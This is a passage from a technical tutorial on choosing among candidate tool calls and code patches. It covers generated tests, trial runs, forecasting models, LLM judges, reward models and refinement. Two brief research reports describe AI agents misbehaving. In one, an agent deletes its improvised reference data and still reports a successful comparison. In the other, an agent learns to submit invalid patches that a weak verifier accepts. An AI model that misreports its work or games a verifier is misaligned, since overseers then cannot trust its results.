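Generated tests can reject good patches. An issue report might ask for an error message without giving its wording, and a test that expects one particular wording then fails every patch that chose another. Suppose a model writes ten tests for an issue, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of failing correct patches for a reason like this. The chance that all ten are sound is

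$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A filter that requires candidates to pass every test would then discard correct patches on about 40 percent of issues. A larger pool may not help, since the same bad test can reject every correct patch. Ranking patches by the number of tests they pass is safer, because a bad test then lowers the score of all correct patches equally and does harm only if some wrong patch passes it.

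More carefully written tests have the same fault. Hyrax (2026) reports that in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, human reviewers judged 249 of 731 tasks to be broken. In one, the examples in the task description had one leading space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the description failed.

Running each test on the original code is a simple way to filter out some bad ones. A test that is supposed to reproduce a bug must fail there, and if it passes, it can't show whether a patch fixes the bug. But a test can also fail for the wrong reason, such as a misspelled import, and then it will fail on every patch too.

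Patches and tests may also be wrong in the same way, because a model that misreads an issue can write a wrong patch and then a test that confirms the misreading. In the calendar example, a model that believes the meeting belongs on Friday would write a check for Friday. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) call this kind of problem test overfitting, and studied it on repository-level issues with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They also asked whether it changes when the model revises its patch after seeing the generated tests.

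Even sound tests let bad patches through if they cover too little. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the human-written tests in SWE-bench often pass patches that leave the issue unresolved. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Gate* (2026) describes a benchmark of the same name, which adds tests based on human reviewers' comments. Of 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 failed the added ones. Even for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, about 30 percent failed. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed agents' patches and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. An execution filter misses such defects, which leaves the selector to catch them.

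### When a trial would change something

Most tools outside software engineering act on something shared with other people. If the pipeline tested eight candidate emails by sending them, the recipient would get all eight. *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of payments, where making several would be unacceptable even if one were correct. There are several ways to run a trial safely, depending on the tool.

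The software can run every candidate call that is read-only, such as a call to `find_events`. The developer has to mark which tools are read-only, and the tools' names can be misleading. For example, opening a message may mark it as read, and a search can cost money.

Some tools offer a **dry run**, which checks a request and reports what it would change without changing anything. A dry run of `update_event` could catch the unknown identifier and the missing permission, and return the event as it would look afterwards. The tool's developer has to build this mode, and it may skip checks that the real call performs. Its result can also be out of date by the time of the real call, for instance if Dana cancels the meeting in between.

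With **sandbox copies**, the software runs each candidate in its own copy of the environment. This gives the fullest information, but it takes work. Song and colleagues needed about 13,000 container images to cover their training tasks, and spread them over several machines. The copies must also have no live connection to the outside. If a copied calendar can still reach the real mail server, moving a meeting during a trial will send real notifications to the guests.

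With **snapshots and rollback**, the software saves the state, runs a candidate, records the result and restores the state before running the next one. Databases do this with transactions, which a program can cancel before they take effect. Anthropic added checkpoints to its coding tool Claude Code in September 2025 so that users can return to an earlier state. A rollback restores only what the snapshot contains, so it can bring back a deleted file but can't recall a sent email. Moving the meeting back on the real calendar would send the guests a second notification without retracting the first.

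Some environments allow none of these. An agent has no copy of a bank's payment system to practise on, and a user's own computer is hard to duplicate. The pipeline can then run the structural filter, have the selector pick a winner, and execute only that candidate. If the winner fails with a permanent error and no side effects, the software can try the runner-up.

### Forecasting the result with DyMo

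A model can also predict what a call would do. Guo and colleagues used a method called DyMo, short for dynamics modelling, to train R7B, a small model from Cohere, to write tool calls and predict what those calls would return. They taught it to predict results using logs from earlier benchmark runs, each with a request, a call and the result. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote two calls per request, the environment ran both, and the model learned from the scores and the actual results.

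At test time, the method no longer runs the calls before choosing. The model samples $k$ calls $y_1, \ldots, y_k$ for a request $x$, forecasts the result of each, and picks the one with the highest predicted probability of success:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \; P(\text{pass} \mid x, y_j)$$

Guo and colleagues call this *self-verification sampling*. The prediction it relies on is narrower than the name "dynamics modelling" suggests. The training data contain full results, such as a weather forecast or an error message, but selection uses only the opening pass-or-error marker. That marker comes from the Berkeley leaderboard's checker, so the model is learning to predict correctness and could in principle mark down the Friday call, which the tool would accept in a real trial.

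These are the results on 683 held-out single-turn requests, weighted by the number of requests in each category:

| How the model answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| One answer, most likely token at each step | 86.7% |
| One random sample | 84.3% |
| Best of 2 by forecast | 86.7% |
| Best of 8 by forecast | 88.2% |
| Best of 64 by forecast | 88.4% |

Choosing from eight candidates scores 3.9 points higher than a random sample, but only 1.5 points higher than the model's ordinary single answer. The effect on consistency is larger. Guo and colleagues found that the model got a request right in all eight trials 75.6 percent of the time with plain sampling, and 86.1 percent of the time when it chose each answer from eight candidates.

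The model can also use the forecast to decide when to refuse. In a further test, it answered only if it gave at least one candidate more than a 92 percent chance of passing. About 94.5 percent of its answers were then right. It refused 24 percent of requests when it had one candidate and 13 percent when it had 64. Refusing is probably worthwhile for payments, because with 64 candidates wrong answers fall from about 12 percent of requests to 5 percent, while correct answers fall from 88 percent to roughly 82 percent.

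Guo and colleagues report that the model often forecast failure for calls that were correct. They give a "true negative ratio" below 50 percent and attribute this to the training data, in which successes came to outnumber failures. But as that ratio is usually defined, the figure would mean that the model forecast success for more than half of the wrong calls, so it isn't clear which error was more common. The test requests also came from the same benchmark as the training requests. A forecaster for a company's own tools would need logs from those tools.

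### Forecasting a test report with SWE-World

SWE-World applies the idea to whole software runs. Sun and colleagues designed it to train coding agents without a container for each project. A simple sandbox actually carries out file searches and edits, because a model that simulated these might invent files. When the agent runs code, one trained model predicts the output. When the agent submits its patch, a second model, the verifier, predicts a test report and then gives a verdict of 1 if all the tests would pass and 0 otherwise.

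The verifier was trained on about 21,000 real test results, half of them successes. A larger model was shown each true result and wrote reasoning that led to it, and the verifier learned to produce such reasoning before its report. To select among eight runs, Sun and colleagues query the verifier three times per run and take the run with the highest average verdict. They list a temperature of 0 for this step, so the three queries should return nearly the same answer and averaging them may add little.

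| Selection from eight runs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None (single run) | 55.0% |
| R2E-Gym verifier, 14 billion parameters | 59.4% |
| OpenHands verifier, 32 billion parameters | 59.6% |
| SWE-World verifier, 32 billion parameters | 68.2% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the SWE-World verifier's lead to its predicted test report, since the other two verifiers go straight from the record of a run to a yes or no. But their appendix shows that the SWE-World verifier, unlike the other two, is also given the reference patch (the project's own fix), the benchmark's hidden tests, and an analysis written with both in view. This makes the comparison look uneven. A working system also couldn't expect to score 68.2 percent, because a bug that is still open has no reference patch.

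The forecasts are often wrong even with this help. The 32-billion-parameter verifier matched the real tests on 75.4 percent of runs, and a 72-billion-parameter version matched them on 77.0 percent. One mispredicted test can reverse a verdict. In a smaller experiment, accuracy was 71.2 percent when the verifier wrote out its reasoning and 57.8 percent when it skipped that step.

Predicting command output during a run also hurts performance. An agent based on the MiniMax-M2.1 model solved 68.4 percent of the problems when its commands were actually executed, but 60.2 percent when the best of the trained models predicted their output. Training against a weak forecaster had even worse results, as an agent rewarded by the verifier without reasoning learned to submit short, invalid patches that the verifier accepted.

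The same research group, Song and colleagues, used simulated feedback for selection in SWE-Master. Choosing among eight runs this way raised the score from 61.4 to 70.8 percent, while a perfect choice would have reached 76.2 percent. They recommend the approach for environments where execution is costly, irreversible or unsafe. Such environments rarely come with a reference solution, so a forecaster there would have to work without one, as the DyMo model does.

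## How does a selector choose among the survivors?

The selector has to pick the candidate that does what the user asked from several that look valid and run without errors. In the meeting example, four candidates remain after the schema checks and the trial run: the move to Friday, the delete-and-create pair, the needless question and the correct update.

### Listwise, pointwise and pairwise judging

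*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines three ways a program can use a judge to choose among candidates. In *listwise* judging, the judge reads all the candidates together and names the best. In *pointwise* judging, it scores each candidate separately, and the program picks the one with the highest score. In *pairwise* judging, it reads two candidates at a time and names the better one, and the program counts the wins.

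| Form | Calls for n candidates | Calls for eight | Does well | Does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | Cheap, with every candidate in view | Long prompts, and the order can sway the choice |
| Pointwise | n | 8 | Calls can run in parallel, and a low score can trigger a refusal | Many candidates get the same score |
| Pairwise, all pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | Usually decides between close candidates | Cost grows with the square of n, and the order can sway the choice |

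The call counts understate the computation needed to compare all pairs. Each of the eight candidates appears in seven comparisons, so the judge reads 56 candidates in total, counting repeats, compared with eight in the other two forms. Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the total to 112.

Listwise judging suits short tool calls, but the records of eight attempts at a 40-turn task may not fit into one prompt. Pairwise judging can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also usually produces a winner even when every candidate is wrong, unless the prompt allows the judge to reject both.

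A judge that only reads and writes text can get simple facts wrong, such as which day of the week a date falls on. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge to run Python code while judging, so it could compute that 11 December 2026 is a Friday. In training, a correct verdict earned the full reward only if it was in the right format and any code ran without errors, with at most three executions. A correct verdict that broke any of these rules earned a tenth of the full reward. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 96 percent of Claude Opus 4's listwise performance on RewardBench 2, a general test for reward models.

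### What the judge should see

A judge of tool calls needs the user's request, the earlier conversation, the schemas and the results of any trial run. In the meeting example, the request rules out Friday, and the earlier `find_events` result rules out the candidate that asks a question. The schemas show that `update_event` can move a meeting without deleting it, and the trial result shows the empty guest list.

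It is less clear whether the judge should see the generator's reasoning, since a generator can explain a wrong patch as confidently as a right one. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* shows every selector in its comparison only the problem and the final patch, citing an earlier finding by R2E-Gym's developers that an agent's written thoughts can influence a verifier too much.

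But hiding the whole run also hides useful evidence. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, describe a task in which an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. In one run, the agent let the slow original query finish, which took about five minutes, and compared the two outputs. In another, it interrupted the original twice, made a copy of the database with extra indexes to produce the reference output, and later deleted the copy and the outputs. The second run's query failed the hidden test. The agent had reported a successful comparison in both runs, so a judge needed the record of commands to see how the second had gone wrong. A reasonable compromise is to show the judge the commands and tool results but leave out the generator's commentary.

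### Reward models trained on tool calls

A reward model replaces the judge's written verdict with a number, $r(x, y)$, for candidate $y$ and context $x$. Developers usually train it on pairs of a better output $y_+$ and a worse one $y_-$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the first output is the better one:

$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_+)}}{e^{r(x,y_+)} + e^{r(x,y_-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

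Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts the model to minimise the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. If the correct call scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, the probability is 88 percent and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12 percent and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the scores apart in the right direction.

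Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Agarwal and colleagues add a small term in training that keeps scores centred on zero, but training never compares calls for different requests. A score of 1.5 may therefore not mean the same on a calendar request as on a payment request, so a developer who wants a minimum score for releasing a call has to test that threshold separately.

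To train IBM's ToolRM models, Agarwal and colleagues took requests with known correct calls from public datasets and had 11 open-weight models answer them. They kept only wrong answers, at most one per request, and paired each with the correct call. This produced 180,000 training examples: 85,000 single-turn, 85,000 multi-turn, and 10,000 in which the system lacked the information it needed to respond. Because models produced the wrong calls, they include subtle errors that a person inventing mistakes might not think of.

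The 11 models might have memorised answers from these public datasets, so Agarwal and colleagues replaced function and parameter names with random strings and shuffled the order of the schema's keys. For example, `update_event` might become `xq7kd`, and the model has to work out what the tool does from its description.

The reward models are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each has a layer that outputs a single number in place of the layer that predicts tokens. On FC-RewardBench, the two larger models beat all the judges and general-purpose reward models in the comparison. The smallest beat gpt-oss-120B, a judge with about 80 times as many parameters.

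ToolRM's training data have two weaknesses. A call counts as wrong if it differs from the reference, even if it would have worked. The correct calls come from the datasets and the wrong ones from models, so a reward model could learn to recognise where a call came from. ToolRM must have learned more than that, because it also improves selection among 32 calls from a single generator.

### A reward model that reasons first

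*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a separate set of models also called ToolRM. Given two candidates, these models write an evaluation of both before choosing the better one. Their training set is much smaller, at 30,000 pairs, and models generated both answers in each pair.

A fixed rule decides which answer is better. An answer with the wrong number of calls scores zero. Otherwise, it is scored by the share of arguments in its calls to the right tools that match the reference. The Friday candidate would score 0.5, because its event identifier matches but its start time doesn't. The better answer in a pair can therefore be partly wrong, which teaches the model to distinguish degrees of error.

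Li and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for naming the better answer and 0 otherwise. They gave it no sample evaluations to copy. They had first tried training a pointwise model on the rule's scores, but it learned to imitate the distribution of the scores and did poorly on new kinds of task.

They also built a harder test than FC-RewardBench, which has only single-turn tasks. Theirs has 2,983 pairs and includes multi-turn tasks, and its wrong answers come from seven strong models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are some of the results:

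| Selector | All tasks | Multi-turn tasks | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | 57.6% | 33.5% | 25% |
| The same model trained as ToolRM | 71.9% | 52.1% | 25% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | 64.2% | 41.0% | 25% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward, scores only | 71.2% | 61.2% | 50% |

The last column matters because the test treats the two kinds of selector differently. A judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and has to be right both times, while a model that scores candidates separately is tested only once per pair. Claude's 41 percent on multi-turn tasks could therefore mean an accuracy of anywhere from 41 to about 70 percent when it sees each pair once. So the test can't show whether reasoning judges are worse than plain reward models on these tasks. It does show that training helped, since the untrained and trained Qwen models were scored by the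 same rule.

### Scoring the parts of a call

Both ToolRMs score complete answers. ToolPRM (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a *process reward model*, meaning that it scores intermediate steps, and it does so as the generator writes each call. It scores the function name, then each argument with its value, then the full set of arguments and the call as a whole. Finally, it scores the whole answer, which may contain several calls. Lin and colleagues also replaced tool and parameter names with random strings.

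At each step ToolPRM predicts a plus or a minus sign. If the model's raw scores for the two signs are $s_+$ and $s_-$, the step's score is

$$\frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+}+e^{s_-}}$$

Lin and colleagues trained one model on labels for whole answers only and another on all the labels. The first judged 98.39 percent of whole answers correctly and the second 99.38 percent, which cuts the error rate from 1.6 to 0.6 percent. These figures overstate how well the models judge, because 79 percent of the test answers were correct, so a model that approved everything would have scored that much. The test data also came from the same pipeline as the training data.

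Scoring the parts of a call lets the program select before the call is finished. The generator proposes $M$ continuations for each of $N$ partial calls, ToolPRM scores them, and the program keeps the best $N$ and repeats. In the meeting example, it could discard the Friday date as soon as it appeared and continue from the Thursday one. Lin and colleagues found that more continuations generally helped, while keeping more partial calls helped little and sometimes did harm. Unlike a mathematical argument, which can recover from a bad step, a call with the wrong function name stays wrong, so any further work on it is wasted. The method requires control over the generator's decoding.

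### Writing criteria before scoring

A judge given a vague question such as "is this patch good?" has to choose its own criteria. In *Agentic Rubrics*, a model first explores the code repository with the same tools a coding agent uses and writes a list of criteria for the task. A judge then marks each candidate against the list without running any code.

The criteria cover four areas: whether the patch changes only what it needs to, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and whether the code should run properly. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential), and the judge gives it a mark $s_i$ of 0 or 1. The candidate's score is

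$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the meeting, the list might require a start on Thursday at 15:00 (weight 3), an unchanged guest list (weight 3), and no unnecessary question (weight 2). The correct update scores 1. The Friday candidate and the delete-and-create pair each score 5/8, and the question scores 3/8.

In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria and GPT-5 graded against them. The table shows how often each selector picked a correct patch from 16 runs of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified. *Oracle selection* means choosing while knowing the right answer, and *recovery* is the share of the gap between random choice and oracle selection that a selector closes.

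| Selector | Problems solved | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 39.6% | 0% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 47.6% | 31% |
| Tests written by a model | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.6% | 38% |
| Judge rates each patch directly | 50.2% | 41% |
| Criteria from the repository | 54.2% | 56% |
| Oracle selection | 65.6% | 100% |

Reading the repository helped the model write specific criteria. One vague criterion required changes to the code that handles relational operators, while the version grounded in the repository specified which method to add and to which class. When the model wrote criteria from the issue alone, the score fell by 1.4 points for this generator and by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B.

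The model that writes the criteria matters more than the model that applies them. With criteria written by frontier models, about 54 percent of problems were solved, compared with about 43 percent with criteria written by Qwen3-32B. Using GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to apply the criteria lowered the solve rate by less than 2 points.

Criteria can also be too specific. The human developers' fixes averaged only 0.82 against Claude Sonnet 4.5's criteria, mostly because some criteria specified where to make the change. For patches that passed the real tests but scored below 0.7, a GPT-5 review found that 54 percent of the failed criteria covered a useful point, such as a missed edge case. The other 46 percent were redundant, overly prescriptive or inconsistent with the task.

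### Expected scores instead of single scores

An ordinary pointwise judge loses information by reporting a single score, because the model assigns a probability to every possible score token before writing one. Suppose a judge uses a scale of 1 to 5. For one candidate, it assigns 60 percent to a score of 5 and 40 percent to 4. For another, it assigns 55 percent to 5, 25 percent to 4 and 20 percent to 3. If the judge reports the most likely score, both candidates get 5. Their expected scores are 4.6 and 4.35, which favour the first.

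Kwok and colleagues built their method, LLM-as-a-Verifier, on this idea. The judge reads two runs in one prompt, analyses them, and scores each on a 20-point scale, with letters for the points so that each score is a single token. The program reads the probabilities at the place where the score appears. For a run $\tau$, it computes the expected score on criterion $c$ in evaluation $k$:

$$e_{c,k}(\tau) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \phi(v_g)\, q_{c,k}(v_g)$$

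Here $v_g$ is one of $G$ score tokens, $\phi(v_g)$ is the number it stands for, and $q_{c,k}(v_g)$ is the probability that the judge gives it. The run's final score $R$ is the average over all $C$ criteria and $K$ repeated evaluations:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{1}{CK} \sum_{c,\,k} e_{c,k}(\tau)$$ Repeating an evaluation reduces random variation between passes, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. The criteria for coding tasks ask whether the run meets the specification, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of errors.

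To test each part, Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare successful and failed runs from Terminal-Bench. An ordinary judge scored the two runs equally in 27 percent of comparisons, while expected scores produced no ties. These are the effects on accuracy:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score token to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
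| From a single criterion to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

These gains overlap, so they can't be summed. Much of the benefit of finer scores probably comes from breaking ties. Kwok and colleagues also measured the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect runs relative to the scores' variation, and this ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the differences follow a normal distribution, that increase would improve accuracy by less than one percentage point.

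Breaking a tie doesn't guarantee picking the correct run. In 100 evaluations of the two database runs described earlier, an ordinary five-point judge preferred the correct run 12 times and gave both runs the same score 88 times. With random tie-breaking, it would have picked the correct run about 56 percent of the time. Comparing expected scores on a 20-point scale produced no ties, but it picked the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times.

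Some providers don't reveal their models' token probabilities. For those models, Kwok and colleagues have the model write its analysis, then give the analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash and use Gemini's token probabilities instead. When GPT-5.5 wrote the analysis, this raised accuracy from 74.9 to 80.1 percent for a single evaluation.

### The pivot tournament

The program still needs to turn pairwise scores into one winner, ideally without comparing all 28 pairs. Kwok and colleagues first rescale $R$ to lie between 0 and 1, then convert each comparison into a share of a win:

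$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$$

The winner of an even contest gets about 0.5, and the largest possible share is 0.73, because the two scores can differ by at most 1. The tournament then works as follows:

1. The program arranges the $N$ candidates in a random ring and compares each with its neighbours, which takes $N$ comparisons.
2. The $k$ candidates with the highest average share become *pivots*.
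3. The program compares every other candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. The candidate with the highest average share over all its comparisons wins.

The average in the last step is necessary because pivots take part in more comparisons than the others. The total is at most

$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With eight candidates and two pivots, that is 8 + 12 + 1 = 21 comparisons. The program actually makes 17 or 18, because it skips pairs it already compared in the ring. Each comparison can need 24 evaluations, since the standard setting is eight repeats for each of three criteria.

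Using a pivot saves more comparisons in larger pools. With 20 runs per Terminal-Bench task, comparing all pairs took 13,111 comparisons and picked a correct run 67.4 percent of the time. Using one pivot took 2,570 comparisons and picked a correct run 65.8 percent of the time.

### How to test a selector

Judges are commonly tested by measuring how well their scores correlate with the true quality of answers across many requests, but this can be badly misleading. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a pointwise judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers to each prompt. The overall correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But recovery was only 21 percent, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for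 a random choice.

The overall correlation was high mostly because some prompts get better answers than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the reference scores. A judge that gives higher scores to the prompts with better answers will agree with the reference scores across prompts, but that doesn't help it choose between four answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg removed this effect by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

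Ties made the problem worse. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave both answers the same score in 67 percent of comparisons. Rescaling the scores doesn't break the ties, because equal scores stay equal.

The gap between the two correlations also appeared with other judges, on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
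|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

These prompts are chat requests, so the numbers needn't carry over to tool calls, but the arithmetic applies to any selector. The expected quality of its choice, $Q$, matters only in comparison with the alternatives:

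$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{selector}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{oracle}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

The test candidates should resemble those in the real pool. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67 percent, although it had become no better at telling similar answers apart. A structural filter would remove many such easy cases before they reached the selector, so a developer should test the selector on the candidates that remain.

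In a separate test with 7,000 pairs, pairwise judging reduced ties from 60 to 4 percent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. When pointwise scores had tied but one answer was better, the pairwise verdict was right about 78 percent of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently distinguish between some answers that it had scored equally. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs contained an obviously bad answer.

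With four candidates, however, the evidence is mixed. Landesberg found a recovery of 51 percent using whatever pairwise verdicts were available for 3,741 prompts, compared with 21 percent using pointwise scores. But in smaller tests that compared all six pairs, pairwise judging had lower recovery than pointwise scoring, at 12 percent versus 26 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 69 percent versus 80 percent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. A pairwise result from pools of two is therefore a poor basis for deciding how to judge a pool of eight.

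Agarwal and colleagues report a more encouraging result for tool calls. They compared 11 reward models' scores on FC-RewardBench with how well those models chose among 32 candidates on five other benchmarks. The correlation averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.94, depending on which model generated the candidates.

This doesn't contradict Landesberg. Both calls in an FC-RewardBench pair answer the same request, so differences between requests can't inflate the score. The 0.84 also measures something different, which is whether reward models that score better on the test also select better. It can help a developer decide which reward model to try first, but it doesn't show how much of the possible gain that model would recover. To find that out, the developer has to sample pools from their own generator, determine which candidates are correct, and measure the recovery.

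### Position, length and self-preference

Judges can also favour a candidate for reasons unrelated to its quality. **Position bias** is a preference for whichever candidate comes first, or last. In Li and colleagues' multi-turn test, most general-purpose judges scored between 34 and 41 percent. A judge that guessed but kept its guess when the candidates were reordered would score about 50 percent, so these judges probably often changed their verdicts when the order changed.

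The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge to compare each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judge calls and turns inconsistent verdicts into ties. Random ordering avoids the extra calls, and Agarwal and colleagues used it when testing judges. It stops the bias from favouring the same candidate every time, but the order can still make an individual choice wrong. Li and colleagues also swapped the order in half of their training examples so that their model couldn't earn rewards by preferring one position.

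In the pivot tournament, each candidate appears once in each position during the ring pass, so a constant preference for one position cancels out on average. The later rounds lack this balance. The pseudocode lists the pivot second whenever it is compared with another candidate. If the prompt uses the same order, a judge that prefers the first position will disadvantage pivots. Randomising the order in those rounds would easily fix this.

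**Length bias** is a preference for longer answers. In Landesberg's results, adding length to a formula that adjusted the judges' scores raised recovery by 2.6 points on average, but agreement with the reference fell by 3.7 points among the comparisons that produced a preference. The adjustment broke more ties, but often in favor of the worse candidate. Specific criteria help because a long explanation doesn't improve a candidate's score on whether the guest list is intact. A developer can also check whether the longest candidate wins more often than it is correct.

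**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote or that resembles its own. If one generator wrote the whole pool, the bias should affect all candidates about equally and seldom change the choice. It matters more in mixed pools. For SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among runs by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, so the judge could have favoured the runs from its own family. Using a judge from a family that contributed no candidates avoids this, and hiding the generators' names and reasoning removes some clues to which model produced each run.

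Pairwise judging helps with ties but may strengthen such biases. Landesberg cites a 2025 study by Jeong and others which found that direct comparison can amplify a judge's biased preferences. A simple check is to give the judge two copies of the same call, one with a longer explanation, then repeat the test with their order swapped. The judge should declare a tie both times.

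## What does refining the chosen candidate add?

Refinement can produce a correct answer that none of the sampled candidates contained, which selection can't do, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It works best when the generator receives new information, such as the result of a failed test, and when the pipeline keeps the original in case the revision is worse.

| Kind of refinement | What the generator receives | What it writes |
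|---|---|---|
| Repair | A failed candidate and its error message | A corrected version |
| Revision | A candidate and a judge's criticism | A rewritten version |
| Merging | Several candidates, or a summary of them | A new answer that draws on all of them |
| Guided rerun | The task and summaries of earlier runs | A complete new run |

### Repair and revision in the meeting example

The call for the unknown event `evt_4172` is a good case for repair. The trial run returns an error such as "event not found", and the software adds the failed call and the error to the context. The context still contains the correct identifier, `evt_4127`, from the earlier `find_events` result, so the generator can copy it. A vaguer message, such as "invalid request", would not identify which argument was wrong.

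The Friday candidate produces no error, so a judge has to find the fault. A useful criticism would be that the user asked for Thursday, 10 December, but `start` is set to 11 December. The generator then changes only the date. Revision would be unnecessary in the original pool, because a judge that notices the wrong day can pick the correct update, but it matters when all eight candidates say Friday.

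Refining only the winner uses the least compute, but several coding systems repair every candidate before selecting one. S\* (2025) samples programs in parallel and debugs each one using its execution results, which raises the chance that the pool contains a correct program. In *CodeMonkeys* (2025), the model develops a test script alongside each draft patch and edits the patch as it runs the script.

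A model that misreads an issue can write tests that repeat the mistake. TEX, a system from Salesforce, reduces this problem by having several agents each write a patch and a test script. It runs every patch against the other agents' tests and shows the agents the results before the next round. *TEX* (2026) argues that running code gives more objective feedback than written criticism alone.

### Checking a revision

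The pipeline runs both filters again on a revised call because, while correcting the date, the generator might swap two digits of the event identifier or add a parameter that isn't in the schema.

The filters won't notice if a mistaken criticism has turned a correct Thursday into a Friday. For that, the selector has to compare the revision with the original. Let $p$ be the chance that the original is correct, $h$ the chance that refinement fixes a wrong answer, and $d$ the chance that it damages a correct one. If the pipeline accepts every revision, its accuracy is

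$$p(1-d) + (1-p)h$$

This is higher than $p$ only if

$$\frac{h}{d} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When half the original answers are correct, refinement helps as long as the fraction of wrong answers it fixes, $h$, is larger than the fraction of correct answers it damages, $d$. When 90 percent are correct, $h$ has to be more than nine times $d$. Refinement therefore becomes riskier as the generator improves.

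Suppose refinement fixes 40 percent of wrong answers and damages 10 percent of correct ones. A generator that is right half the time improves to 65 percent, but one that is right 90 percent of the time drops to 85 percent. Now suppose a selector compares the original and refined answers and, when only one is correct, picks it 80 percent of the time. With this selector, the better generator improves to 91.4 percent. The selector should preferably not be the judge whose criticism guided the refinement, since that judge will probably favour the refined answer.

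*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes two versions of repeated refinement, in which each run builds on the previous one. The first is used when a test is available and returns a run that passes it. The second is used when there is no test and returns the last run, even if an earlier run was better.

*Scale and Selection* (2026) tested such protection on a different kind of object, a robot agent's harness, which is the prompts and code around the model. When the system accepted every revision, results got worse within ten rounds. When it kept a revision only if it beat the current version on the same test cases, results improved over thirty rounds. However, most of the improvement was limited to the cases used for the comparison. With ten cases, success on them rose from 30 to 70 percent, but success on new cases rose only from 51 to 54 percent. With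 five cases, success on new cases fell to 47 percent. Comparing versions prevents a steady decline, but repeated comparisons on a few cases also favor revisions that score well by luck.

### Apple's comparison of revision and selection

Ta and colleagues compared revision with selection, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the generator. For revision, a second model, the reviewer, checked each proposed tool call before it ran. If the reviewer found an error, the software added the criticism to the context and the generator tried again, for up to five rounds. For selection, the generator wrote five candidates and the reviewer picked one. In a variant called grading, the reviewer scored each candidate from 0 to 1, and the highest-scoring candidate was selected.

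On τ²-Bench, GPT-4o was also the reviewer. The first prompt was a short general instruction, while the second told the reviewer to check the conversation, the policy and any preconditions. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs of the benchmark:

| Method | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 42.0% | 62.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% |
| Revision, first prompt | 40.7% | 62.6% | 64.0% | 55.8% |
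| Revision, second prompt | 40.7% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 52.9% |
| Selection, first prompt | 42.7% | 61.1% | 38.0% | 47.3% |
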